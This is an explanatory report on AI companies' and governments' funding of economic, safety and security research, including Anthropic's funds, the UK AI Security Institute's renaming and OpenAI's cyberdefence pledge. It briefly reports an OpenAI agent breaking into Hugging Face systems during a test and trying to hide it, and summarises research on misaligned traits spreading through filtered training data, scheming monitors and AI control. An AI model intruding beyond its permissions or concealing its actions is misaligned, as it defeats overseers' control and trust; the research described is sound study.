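On 10 June 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund. Details were scant that day, as Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, noted. The company supplied more of them on 22 July in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The fund pays outsiders to test what governments and employers could do if AI puts many people out of work. It has five priorities:

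- how employers introduce AI, for example whether workers do better when they help to design the new system
- retraining, job placement and apprenticeships, including what happens to young professionals if AI does the junior tasks
- income support for people who stay unemployed much longer than today's insurance schemes assume
- ways to give people a share of the gains from AI, such as investment accounts or dividends
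- public spending on jobs in teaching, libraries, community health and similar services

Anthropic mostly wants experiments, such as randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random which people or firms get a programme, so that a later difference between the groups is probably due to the programme. The company also welcomes pilots where a trial would add little. One suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand a retraining scheme that works on a small scale, to see whether it would still work in a crisis.

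Such experiments are expensive, and most grants are to be between $5 million and $30 million. At those sizes, $200 million would pay for roughly seven to 40 projects. The Anthropic programme that preceded the fund offered only $10,000 to $50,000 per grant, so the smallest typical grant is now 100 times the largest old one. The company found that it could not manage many small grants at once. It will not directly fund anything under $1 million, and individuals can apply only through an institution. These rules exclude much of the academic economics that a single professor and a few students could do.

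The research agenda does not mention outside reviewers, and Anthropic writes throughout as if it will choose the projects itself. The agenda also does not say over what period the money will be spent. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any awards, which is not surprising for grants of this size a few months after the call. It wants grantees to publish what they learn at key milestones rather than wait for final results. The agenda does not require grantees to get the company's approval for papers, though individual grant agreements could.

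Anthropic has an interest in the results, because the fund will test policies that the company proposed in June and favourable findings would help it promote them. But some of the topics could cost it money. Researchers may compare taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation as ways to pay for income support, and Anthropic would presumably owe all three. Benkler's worry about companies choosing the questions fits this fund better than a suspicion of rigged results. Nearly all the suggested projects assume rapid progress in AI and examine how society can adapt to it. Anthropic welcomes proposals outside its priorities, and an economist who wanted to study whether slower deployment would protect workers would have to rely on that.

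The company announced a second programme on the same day, a $150 million national fellowship called Claude Corps, which brought the total to $350 million. It pays early-career workers to help nonprofits use AI and, unlike Anthropic's fellowships in AI safety, is not a research programme. According to Fortune (2026), at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free credits for Claude, the company's AI model. With 400 hosts, the cash grants would total only about $4 million, so most of the budget presumably covers the fellows' pay and other costs.

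### A pledge of 5% of the company

In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November, and the Associated Press put its value at the end of that day at roughly $1.75 trillion, 5% of which is about $87.5 billion.

This figure is approximate, partly because the share price has moved so much. At the offer price of $83, the stake would have been worth about $75 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on the second day, which would make the stake worth about $80 billion. Anthropic also sold many new shares in the offering, so if it had fixed the number of pledged shares in October, they would now be slightly less than 5% of the company.

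For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund's initial 5% would be worth $50 billion. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion and the board added the 2%, the fund would hold 7%, worth $105 billion, more than double its initial value. But the board could decline to add the shares if it wanted to keep them for other purposes.

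It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the pledge. Their approval was still needed on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), and three weeks later the Associated Press still described the shares as pledged. Approval should not be hard to get, because the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general stockholder vote under the share structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders could therefore pass the proposal alone in an ordinary vote after the listing.

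The fund is only part of what Anthropic says will go to the public good. Its co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) gives the company's estimate that these commitments total roughly 20% of its shares, or $350 billion at the first-day price. Some founders and staff may well give to AI safety, but those are personal gifts, and the company has not said what they will pay for.

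### A subsidiary in place of a charity

The Public Benefit Fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a 501(c)(3), the usual tax-exempt charity in the United States, so that it can switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which replaces one of the legal restrictions that a charity would have faced.

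Other restrictions have no replacement so far. A charity must use its assets for charitable purposes and publish an annual tax return, but a subsidiary has neither duty. Reporters could work out what OpenAI's nonprofit had given away from its tax returns. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish accounts, which should show very large gifts but perhaps not who received them.

The shares also stay inside the corporate group until the fund sells them or gives them away. A company doesn't become richer by owning its own shares through a subsidiary, and other stockholders' share of the profits shrinks only when an outsider acquires those shares. The $87.5 billion is therefore best understood as the most Anthropic could give at that share price. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, by contrast, belongs to a separate legal entity, even if the two boards overlap.

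EconoTimes reported in late October that the fund's governance and beneficiaries were undecided. Because Anthropic owns the fund, the company's board will presumably make the final decision on both unless it gives that power away. The board has seven seats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects three directors by itself, and the founders' voting majority is enough to elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to agree, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine the directors' everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of them.

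### No share reserved for safety research

Anthropic has not reserved any of the Public Benefit Fund for safety research, and its stated reasons for creating the fund suggest the money will go to other work. It keeps AI safety, interpretability and applied biomedical research inside the company because they have commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is meant to let it do new things. Anthropic's example is again the labour market, where it thinks the pace of AI may call for something bolder than the $200 million.

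This division makes sense for much safety work. A company that sells AI agents needs them to follow instructions, so it has a commercial reason to pay for that research. The division is harder to apply to research that has public value but could hurt the company, such as an outside test that finds a reason to delay a profitable model. Anthropic has little commercial reason to pay for such research, so by the company's own logic the fund would be a good place for it. The announcement doesn't exclude such grants.

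### Fellowships, free access and outside evaluations

Anthropic's most direct support for alignment researchers outside its staff is the Anthropic Fellows Program, which it announced in December 2024. Research topics include scalable oversight, interpretability and AI control. The first round offered 10 to 15 people six months of full-time research with a mentor from the company. Each fellow would get $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. That is roughly $115,000 per fellow, or $1.1 million to $1.7 million for the whole round. Anthropic later raised the weekly stipend to $3,850 for four-month placements.

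Fellows choose projects with their mentors, so the company strongly influences the subjects. They are expected to publish, and two papers from 2025 are examples of the programme's work.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the numbers contained a pattern only a closely related model could pick up. Developers often train models on text written by other models, so checking that text for bad content may not be enough.

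In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it displayed a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up, and again while it avoided the trait. The average difference gave them a direction in that activity which they could measure or change. How far the activity shifted in that direction during further training predicted how strongly the model would acquire the trait. Oddly, pushing the model toward the trait during training made it less likely to have the trait afterwards, apparently because the model no longer had to shift that way to fit the training data. The researchers tested this on two fairly small open-weight models, and a trait that a model was concealing might be harder to find.

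Anthropic also gives outside safety researchers free credits to use its models, and since July 2024 it has offered to fund organisations that build evaluations. For this funding, it gave priority to tests of whether a model could assist with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or could act dangerously on its own. These priorities largely overlap with those of the AI Safety Fund. The company published no total for either offer, so the scale of its support is not publicly known.

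Access can help an evaluator more than money can. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share filing as a commitment to keep such evaluators regardless of what its rivals do. On his reading, Anthropic will take its other proposed steps for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does.

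### How the sums compare

| Support | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $87.5 billion at the first-day close | Undecided in October 2026; Anthropic's example is jobs |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Outside research on jobs and the economy |
| Claude Corps | $150 million | Helping nonprofits use AI |
| Fellows Program, first round | About $1.1 million to $1.7 million, calculated from its terms | AI safety research |
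| Free model access | No total published | Outside research on safety and alignment |
| Outside evaluations | No total published | Tests of dangerous capabilities and safety |

The $200 million for economic research would pay for more than 100 rounds of fellowships on the first round's terms. It is more than five times the Alignment Project's total funding, including the money from governments and charities. The largest programme the OpenAI Foundation has announced since its reorganisation is also for jobs and the economy.

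### Why the largest programme is about jobs

Anthropic presents economic disruption as only one of the risks of AI. In its explanation of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it lists possible harms ranging from economic disruption to "fundamental threats to humanity". The policy proposals it published with the $200 million pledge would let the US government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

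Anthropic says it funds economic research because it should help pay for the remedies it recommends. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that these include measures private firms do not usually finance. Amodei has written that he talks about job losses so that governments and companies have time to prepare. There is also a practical reason for the difference in size. A trial that gives thousands of people a livable income for several years costs tens of millions of dollars, while a fellow can test an idea on a small model for a few thousand.

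Public pressure probably also mattered. On the day of the June announcement, President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) places the October pledge in the context of the coming share offering and an increasingly hostile public reaction to AI. Voters worry about their jobs, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to respond to that worry. The research could be useful even if this pressure helped motivate the funding.

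Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more critical. He argues that the share filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as saying that the business depends on using AI to improve AI, the feedback loop that Christiano fears could end in a permanent loss of control.

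Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Research on retraining is unlikely to be that test, because its findings would rarely require Anthropic to hold back a product, whereas findings about alignment might.

The best defence of Anthropic's priorities is that it spends its safety money in-house. The company argues that effective safety research depends on building frontier models. That claim is too broad if it covers all safety research. *Persona Vectors* used only small models that anyone can download, and the Alignment Project pays mathematicians and economists who may not need a frontier model.

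Anthropic does not appear to have published how much it spends on alignment, and the figure would be hard to define, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and easier to sell. The amount could be large. Zinner reports that the company is contracted to pay $70.7 billion in the year from the end of September 2026, or about $194 million a day, which is close to the entire Economic Futures Research Fund. Nearly all of its long-term commitments are for computing power and infrastructure. If alignment researchers used 1% of what the year's payments buy, their share would be worth about $700 million, far more than Anthropic has promised in cash to all its named outside programmes. Without a published breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether the true share is above or below 1%.

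## What the programmes mean by safety and security

The word "security" causes confusion across all the programmes, because funders use it for at least four kinds of work:

- Protecting AI systems from attackers, who might steal a model, tamper with its training data or plant instructions where an agent will read them. One project at CRAIG, the Ohio State centre, automatically attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses.
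- Defending ordinary computer networks with AI. Morgan State University has a grant from the AI Safety Fund to compare how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.
- Preventing people from using AI for biological or cyber attacks. The same fund supports Faculty AI's automated red teaming for biosecurity risks, which presumably uses software to search for ways of getting dangerous help from a model.
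- Protecting the public from misaligned AI. The Alignment Project supports LawZero's Scientist AI, which AISI describes as groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems.

These kinds of work overlap. FAR.AI's grant, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models", appears to concern attacks on a model's safeguards. Someone who gets past those safeguards has attacked an AI system and may then misuse it.

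### How researchers separate the two words

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by whether the harm is intended. In its example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. Noise is a safety problem, and she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that Bob can tell if the message has been corrupted. But a checksum will not stop Eve, who alters the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to match. Eve is a security problem, and Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Because the defences are different, a funder that confuses safety with security could pay for the wrong one.

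On this test, safety covers accidents, biased outputs and misaligned goals, up to and including existential threats. Security covers theft, tampering and deliberate misuse. LawZero's project is safety research, even though its funder has "security" in its name. Morgan State's project does not fit either definition well, because both definitions describe properties of an AI system and the university is studying people who defend networks.

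The test works less well for a scheming AI system. Lin and colleagues' definitions put the problem under safety because no human attacker is involved. But a system that hides its aims behaves more like Eve than like noise, and a defence designed for accidents would probably fail against it. Researchers in AI control therefore borrow methods from security and treat the model as a possible enemy.

Other authors distinguish safety from security differently. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety problem and uses "security" only for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks. Faculty AI's project would be safety research under that definition but security research under Lin and colleagues' own. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), published by a member of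 CRAIG, includes accountability in AI security, whereas NSF and Amazon treated accountability as part of their fairness programme.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, uses three criteria that do not depend on an attacker:

- Reference: safety means keeping risk to a level that society tolerates, while security means enforcing a policy that the system's owner writes.
- Scope: safety concerns the whole system, including its users and the misuse that designers should foresee. Security protects a boundary, often around a single component.
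- End state: safety work can stop, at least for a time, when the remaining risk is tolerable. Security work against an opponent who keeps adapting has no natural end.

Singhal uses guns to distinguish security from safety. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society is safe from guns only if people do not get shot, which also depends on laws, training and norms. He concludes that AI developers' safety frameworks are mostly about security, because each developer sets the limits and then checks whether its own model stays within them.

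Singhal's criteria would also reclassify some of the funded work. Apollo's monitors for scheming check whether an agent has done something forbidden, so they are closer to security. The OpenAI Foundation's plans for cleaner indoor air are closer to safety, because they would reduce harm from a pathogen regardless of what any model did. Singhal accepts that the boundary between the two is not fixed, and that security measures can make people safer. The criteria are harder to apply to existential risk, because no society has agreed on a tolerable chance of extinction.

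In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) mainly criticise the lack of agreed limits on risk. They use "safety" as engineers do, to mean preventing a system from harming its surroundings. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed limiting each person's risk of death from nuclear power to at most 1 in 10,000 per year. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced such limits with looser standards of their own. They also say these groups use an alleged arms race and "speculative" existential risks to justify rapid military use of AI. Their argument is about military systems, and it applies better to lobbying than to grants for restraining AI.

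Companies' use of "safety" has broadened over time. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's publications and website, found few mentions of safety between 2016 and 2018. The term later became a hub on the website that also covered related concerns. Such a broad label makes a company's safety work look unified but gives outsiders little idea of which risks the company is working on.

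### How the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, the institute's stated aim covered everything from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to losing control of AI. In May 2024 the government announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning the effects of AI on society and its institutions. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, as wanting to make AI safe "across the whole of society". The institute eventually chose 20 projects.

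Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, changed the name on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also said that reducing AI's risks helps the economy grow, because businesses will use AI only if they trust it.

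The renamed institute's focus explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee that his department was handling bias through other schemes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and human control of AI. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In his speech Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and he repeated in his letter that risks might come from AI models themselves. But the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives weapons, cyberattacks and crime as examples and does not mention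 loss of control. Anyone who read only the press release could easily have concluded that the institute now dealt only with misuse.

Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ministers justified this by playing down its earlier interest in bias. In its written statement on the renaming, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), the government said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been on security from the start. The 2023 aim and the 2024 grants are evidence against "always", although they do not show how much time the institute's scientists had spent on bias.

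Some experts thought the change was substantial. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that they worried the government was moving from safety to national security. One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society. *Position* (2026) describes the new name as part of a wider pattern. Later in 2025, the United States replaced its own AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The focus in the names of the international summits also changed, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. The paper concedes that each change had its own cause, but argues that together they moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

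The institute's later grants are better evidence of what it means by security than its new name is. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the name change, it opened the Challenge Fund, which covered cyberattacks and misuse. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which offered grants up to five times as large for research on misaligned AI, a risk the press release had left out.

The institute has since moved closer to the prime minister, as ministers broke up Kyle's old department in July 2026 and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The announcement does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge, so it is unclear who is now responsible for the bias work Kyle had said his department would do. The institute's current mission statement, in the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, uses neither "safety"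 nor "security" and describes its task as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

### OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence

The largest sum that any of these funders has promised specifically for security is OpenAI's $1 billion for defending computer networks. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the commitment, called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, on 3 September 2026. Daybreak is OpenAI's cyberdefence service. One version uses the company's main models for common defensive work, and another gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks.

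The support is for organisations that run essential services but cannot afford much security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists water and wastewater systems, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, and the volunteers and staff who maintain open-source software. American organisations come first, and OpenAI said it intended to include partner countries within weeks. The models can help recipients review old code, find weak points and test repairs.

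OpenAI describes the $1 billion in two ways in its announcement. It first says the sum covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Later, it commits "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access" and aims for defenders to use it within six months. Under the second description, the whole sum could be access to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI gives no separate figure for training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the commitment is not cash.

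The value of the pledge depends on how OpenAI prices the service. "Subsidised" does not necessarily mean free, and OpenAI has not said whether the $1 billion is the full price or only the discount. Either way, supplying the service probably costs the company less than $1 billion.

Six months is also a short time for small organisations to use $1 billion, or about $167 million a month, especially as many of the intended recipients have few technical staff. OpenAI plans to train some of them through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American public bodies share information about cyber threats. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the company has not said how many organisations will be in the first group. The number of serious weaknesses the recipients fix would be a better measure than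 the amount they use.

OpenAI describes none of the pledge as research funding. The closest thing to research in the announcement is the pilot, which is meant to produce a method that other organisations can copy. OpenAI also published the design of its own system for finding and repairing software flaws, but that is in-house work. The programme should not count toward a total for AI safety research, where it would be far larger than everything else, even though it may prevent a great deal of damage and a water utility may well need network repairs more than research. The $1 billion is more than 130 times OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, though the grant was money and the pledge is mostly or entirely a service.

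OpenAI had commercial and political reasons to make the offer. The same day, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) adds that the company was under pressure because one of its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July and had tried to hide what it did. In that incident OpenAI failed to control its own agent, whereas the pledge is mainly about attacks by people who use AI. Fixing network vulnerabilities helps against both kinds of break-in, but it does not make an agent less likely to attempt one.

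### The words that funders use for harm

Funding documents also differ in how plainly they describe the worst outcomes. The bluntest was OpenAI's Superalignment announcement of July 2023, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*. By December, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* was inviting outside researchers to work on "large risks".

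Anthropic is harder to compare, because its largest research fund is about jobs and its Public Benefit Fund had no settled purpose in October. According to Anthropic, a smaller $5 million programme pays for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. The table therefore uses the company's legal purpose, which Willison (2026) quotes from its corporate documents and which describes a benefit rather than a harm.

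| Document | Phrase | Names extinction? | Names loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon's 2021 call | "potential adverse biases" | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum's page for the AI Safety Fund | "public safety and security" | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's page for the Alignment Project | "ways we cannot fully understand or control" | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Superalignment announcement, quoted by the South China Morning Post | "disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" | Yes | Yes |
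| OpenAI's Fast Grants announcement | "potentially pose large risks" | No | Indirectly, by asking how people can steer smarter systems |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience plan, by Zaremba | "solidify humanity's control of the models we create" | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge | "AI-enabled cyber attacks" | No | No |
| Anthropic's legal purpose, quoted by Willison | "the long term benefit of humanity" | No | No |

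Of the documents in the table, only the Superalignment announcement, in which OpenAI promised computing power to its own staff, uses the word "extinction". The documents that offer support to outsiders may omit it partly because researchers cannot run experiments on extinction. A call for proposals has to name smaller problems that they can test, such as whether a monitor catches a deceptive model.

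The wording can also understate what a programme funds. The AI Safety Fund's page does not mention loss of control, yet the fund supports Apollo's work on scheming. OpenAI's language has not softened steadily since 2023. In March 2026 Taylor wrote that the OpenAI Foundation wanted AI systems to be "safer by default", a phrase that could describe almost any product. Three months later Zaremba wrote of keeping humanity in control and warned that models could "break out".

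### Does security language help research on severe risks?

One view is that describing work on severe risks as "security" wins support that "safety" might not. Governments have long accepted that they must protect the public from attack, and a minister can defend spending on such protection more easily than spending on a hypothetical superintelligence. The Alignment Project fits this view. AISI described misaligned AI as a risk to "our collective security", and both governments and companies backed the fund. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined in 2026, the UK government called alignment "crucial for the security of advanced AI systems" and for their long-term adoption.

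It is hard to show that the word "security" brought in the money, because AI companies had already paid for research on severe risks under the name of safety, for example through the AI Safety Fund. The government's announcement also emphasised public trust and economic growth at least as much as security. But an unpopular label can clearly cost researchers money. NSF's cuts in 2025 threatened fairness researchers but probably not people working on "security".

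The opposing view is that security language pushes funders toward misuse and away from misalignment and fairness. The evidence from Britain is strong on fairness, because the government announced the new name and the exclusion of bias together. The risk that funders will neglect misalignment is less obvious. Security work usually starts from adversaries, such as hackers or terrorists, and officials already have agencies and methods for dealing with them. A model that develops harmful goals during training involves no such adversary, so it is easy to leave out, as the government did in its press release. Nearly all of OpenAI's $1 billion likewise addresses attacks by people.

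The Alignment Project is the best evidence against this second view, at least for misalignment, because an institute with "security" in its name funded research on AI systems that nobody is misusing. But it is only one programme, and AISI has not repeated it. AISI may have funded it more because of particular staff, such as Irving, than because of the institute's name.

Security work can also be more secret. Kyle told the Munich conference that Britain would share the results of the institute's tests with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. Secrecy is reasonable for a test that reveals how to make a weapon. If the same secrecy spread to research on misalignment, other scientists could not check the results, and the public would have to trust governments and companies that their systems were under control.

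## What company-funded research studies, and whether the money shapes it

AI companies' own employees do much of the research those companies fund, and lists of outside grants leave it out. Published papers are the best public record of this work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

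The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers took most of them from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and added others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half for OpenAI. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

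The researchers then used an OpenAI model to sort each safety paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability and transparency, privacy and security, ethics and bias, the safety of AI agents, policy and governance, and risks after release, such as addictive products. Company papers were concentrated in alignment and testing, while universities produced most of the influential work on ethics and bias.

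Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting it as a whole. Their choice of subjects also matters to other researchers, because company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers.

### Few papers on high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues mainly complain that companies publish little about what their systems do after release. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the safety papers. The table gives their count for each area, with percentages calculated from the counts.

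| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university total | Share of company total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
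| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Audits, documentation and standards | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Medicine, misinformation and finance account for nearly all of the universities' lead. On accuracy, the companies published about twice the share that the universities did. Customers complain about wrong answers and broken code, so a commercial motive would lead companies to study accuracy. In several other areas the two groups are almost equal, and both have published very little.

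These totals are rough because they come from a keyword search. Words such as "hospital" and "clinician" also match papers on medical uses of AI that don't deal with risk. Only 26% of the papers found with medical keywords counted as safety research, and only 18% of those found with finance keywords did. The search would also miss a paper that described a medical risk in other words.

The counts include only published papers, so they don't show how much research companies do. Only four papers in the collection deal with moderation and filtering, although AI companies constantly run filters on their products. They presumably study how well the filters work and keep the results to themselves. Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases to stay competitive. Because outsiders miss out on knowledge in both cases, Strauss and colleagues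 want companies to open their records of how released systems behave. Academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and the law would protect companies that shared the data.

### Commercial motives and existential-risk thinking

Strauss and colleagues blame two influences for the pattern: "Commercial incentives and 'x-risk' [existential risk] ideology shape research priorities." They argue that a company gains little by publishing evidence that its product misleads patients or encourages dependence in teenagers, because regulators and plaintiffs could use it against the company. They also argue that alignment and evaluation research grew out of philosophical writing about existential risk, which treated the model itself as the source of danger. As a result, researchers in these fields study models in the laboratory and pay less attention to the products built around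 them.

The data can't test this explanation because they record only subjects, authors and citations. Evidence of motives would have to come from budgets, rejected proposals, papers that lawyers held back or interviews with staff. The alignment category is especially hard to interpret because it covers both making a chatbot helpful, which sells subscriptions, and stopping a model from seeking power, which mainly matters to people who fear loss of control. A rise in alignment papers would therefore fit either a commercial motive or a concern about loss of control. It would also fit OpenAI's own explanation that company researchers have models and computing power that others lack, and choose work that uses them.

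A better test would separate the two kinds of alignment paper and then compare companies. If existential-risk thinking shapes research, Anthropic should devote a larger share of its papers to power-seeking than Microsoft does. Commercial influence should appear as a shift in a company's subjects after it launches a product or faces a lawsuit. The paper contains some hints of commercial influence. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, as the company turned from pure research toward the Gemini chatbot, and it publishes heavily on privacy and security, which cloud customers need.

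The study's philanthropic sponsors included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also gave to the AI Safety Fund. That fund pays mostly for model testing, the kind of work that Strauss and colleagues think already gets too much attention from companies, so in this case having the same donor did not lead to agreement.

### Companies beyond the leading laboratories

The five companies in that sample publish far more on these subjects than most businesses do. Ahmed and colleagues studied a much wider group in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024). Their January 2026 revision reports that, of 519 firms that do AI research, 34.5% published at least one paper on responsible AI between 2010 and 2022. IBM, Google and Microsoft matched elite universities in output, so a few large companies did much of the industry's work. The period ends just as ChatGPT appeared,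 so the study covers the field before the present boom.

More recently, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what large companies tell the public about AI risk. It covered 539 public documents, such as annual reports and AI policies, from 200 listed companies, made up of the 100 largest in the world and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers looked for acknowledgment of 24 AI risks and found that 32% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged none. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

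Companies acknowledged discrimination more often than any other risk. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies, 11 mentioned discrimination and only two mentioned misalignment. The researchers compared the documents with the opinions of 272 experts and found no clear relationship between how severe the experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it. None of the largest 100 companies acknowledged the risk that developers might race to release AI at the expense of safety, which the experts rated among the most severe.

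This seems to contradict Strauss and colleagues, who found company researchers moving away from bias and toward alignment. The difference is partly because the two studies cover different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample in December 2025. Annual reports also serve a different purpose from research papers. Companies write them for investors, with lawyers' help, and discrimination, unlike misalignment, is an established legal liability. Alphabet's researchers can publish on alignment without the company mentioning it in its annual report. Saeri and colleagues' result still suggests that existential-risk thinking has not spread far among large companies in general, whatever its influence in a few AI laboratories.

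Commonwealth Bank of Australia sponsored the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Their research group at MIT also receives money from some of the companies in the sample. A sponsor could do most to soften a study like this at the design stage, for example by widening the definition of "acknowledge". But the main findings are not flattering to any company in the sample, and the researchers published their data and code, so a sceptic can recode the documents with a stricter definition.

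### Industry ties among AI ethics faculty

Comparing company papers with university papers would show the effect of company money only if the universities had none. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) investigated how much universities have. They searched the public CVs and web pages of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley are also among the six universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample.

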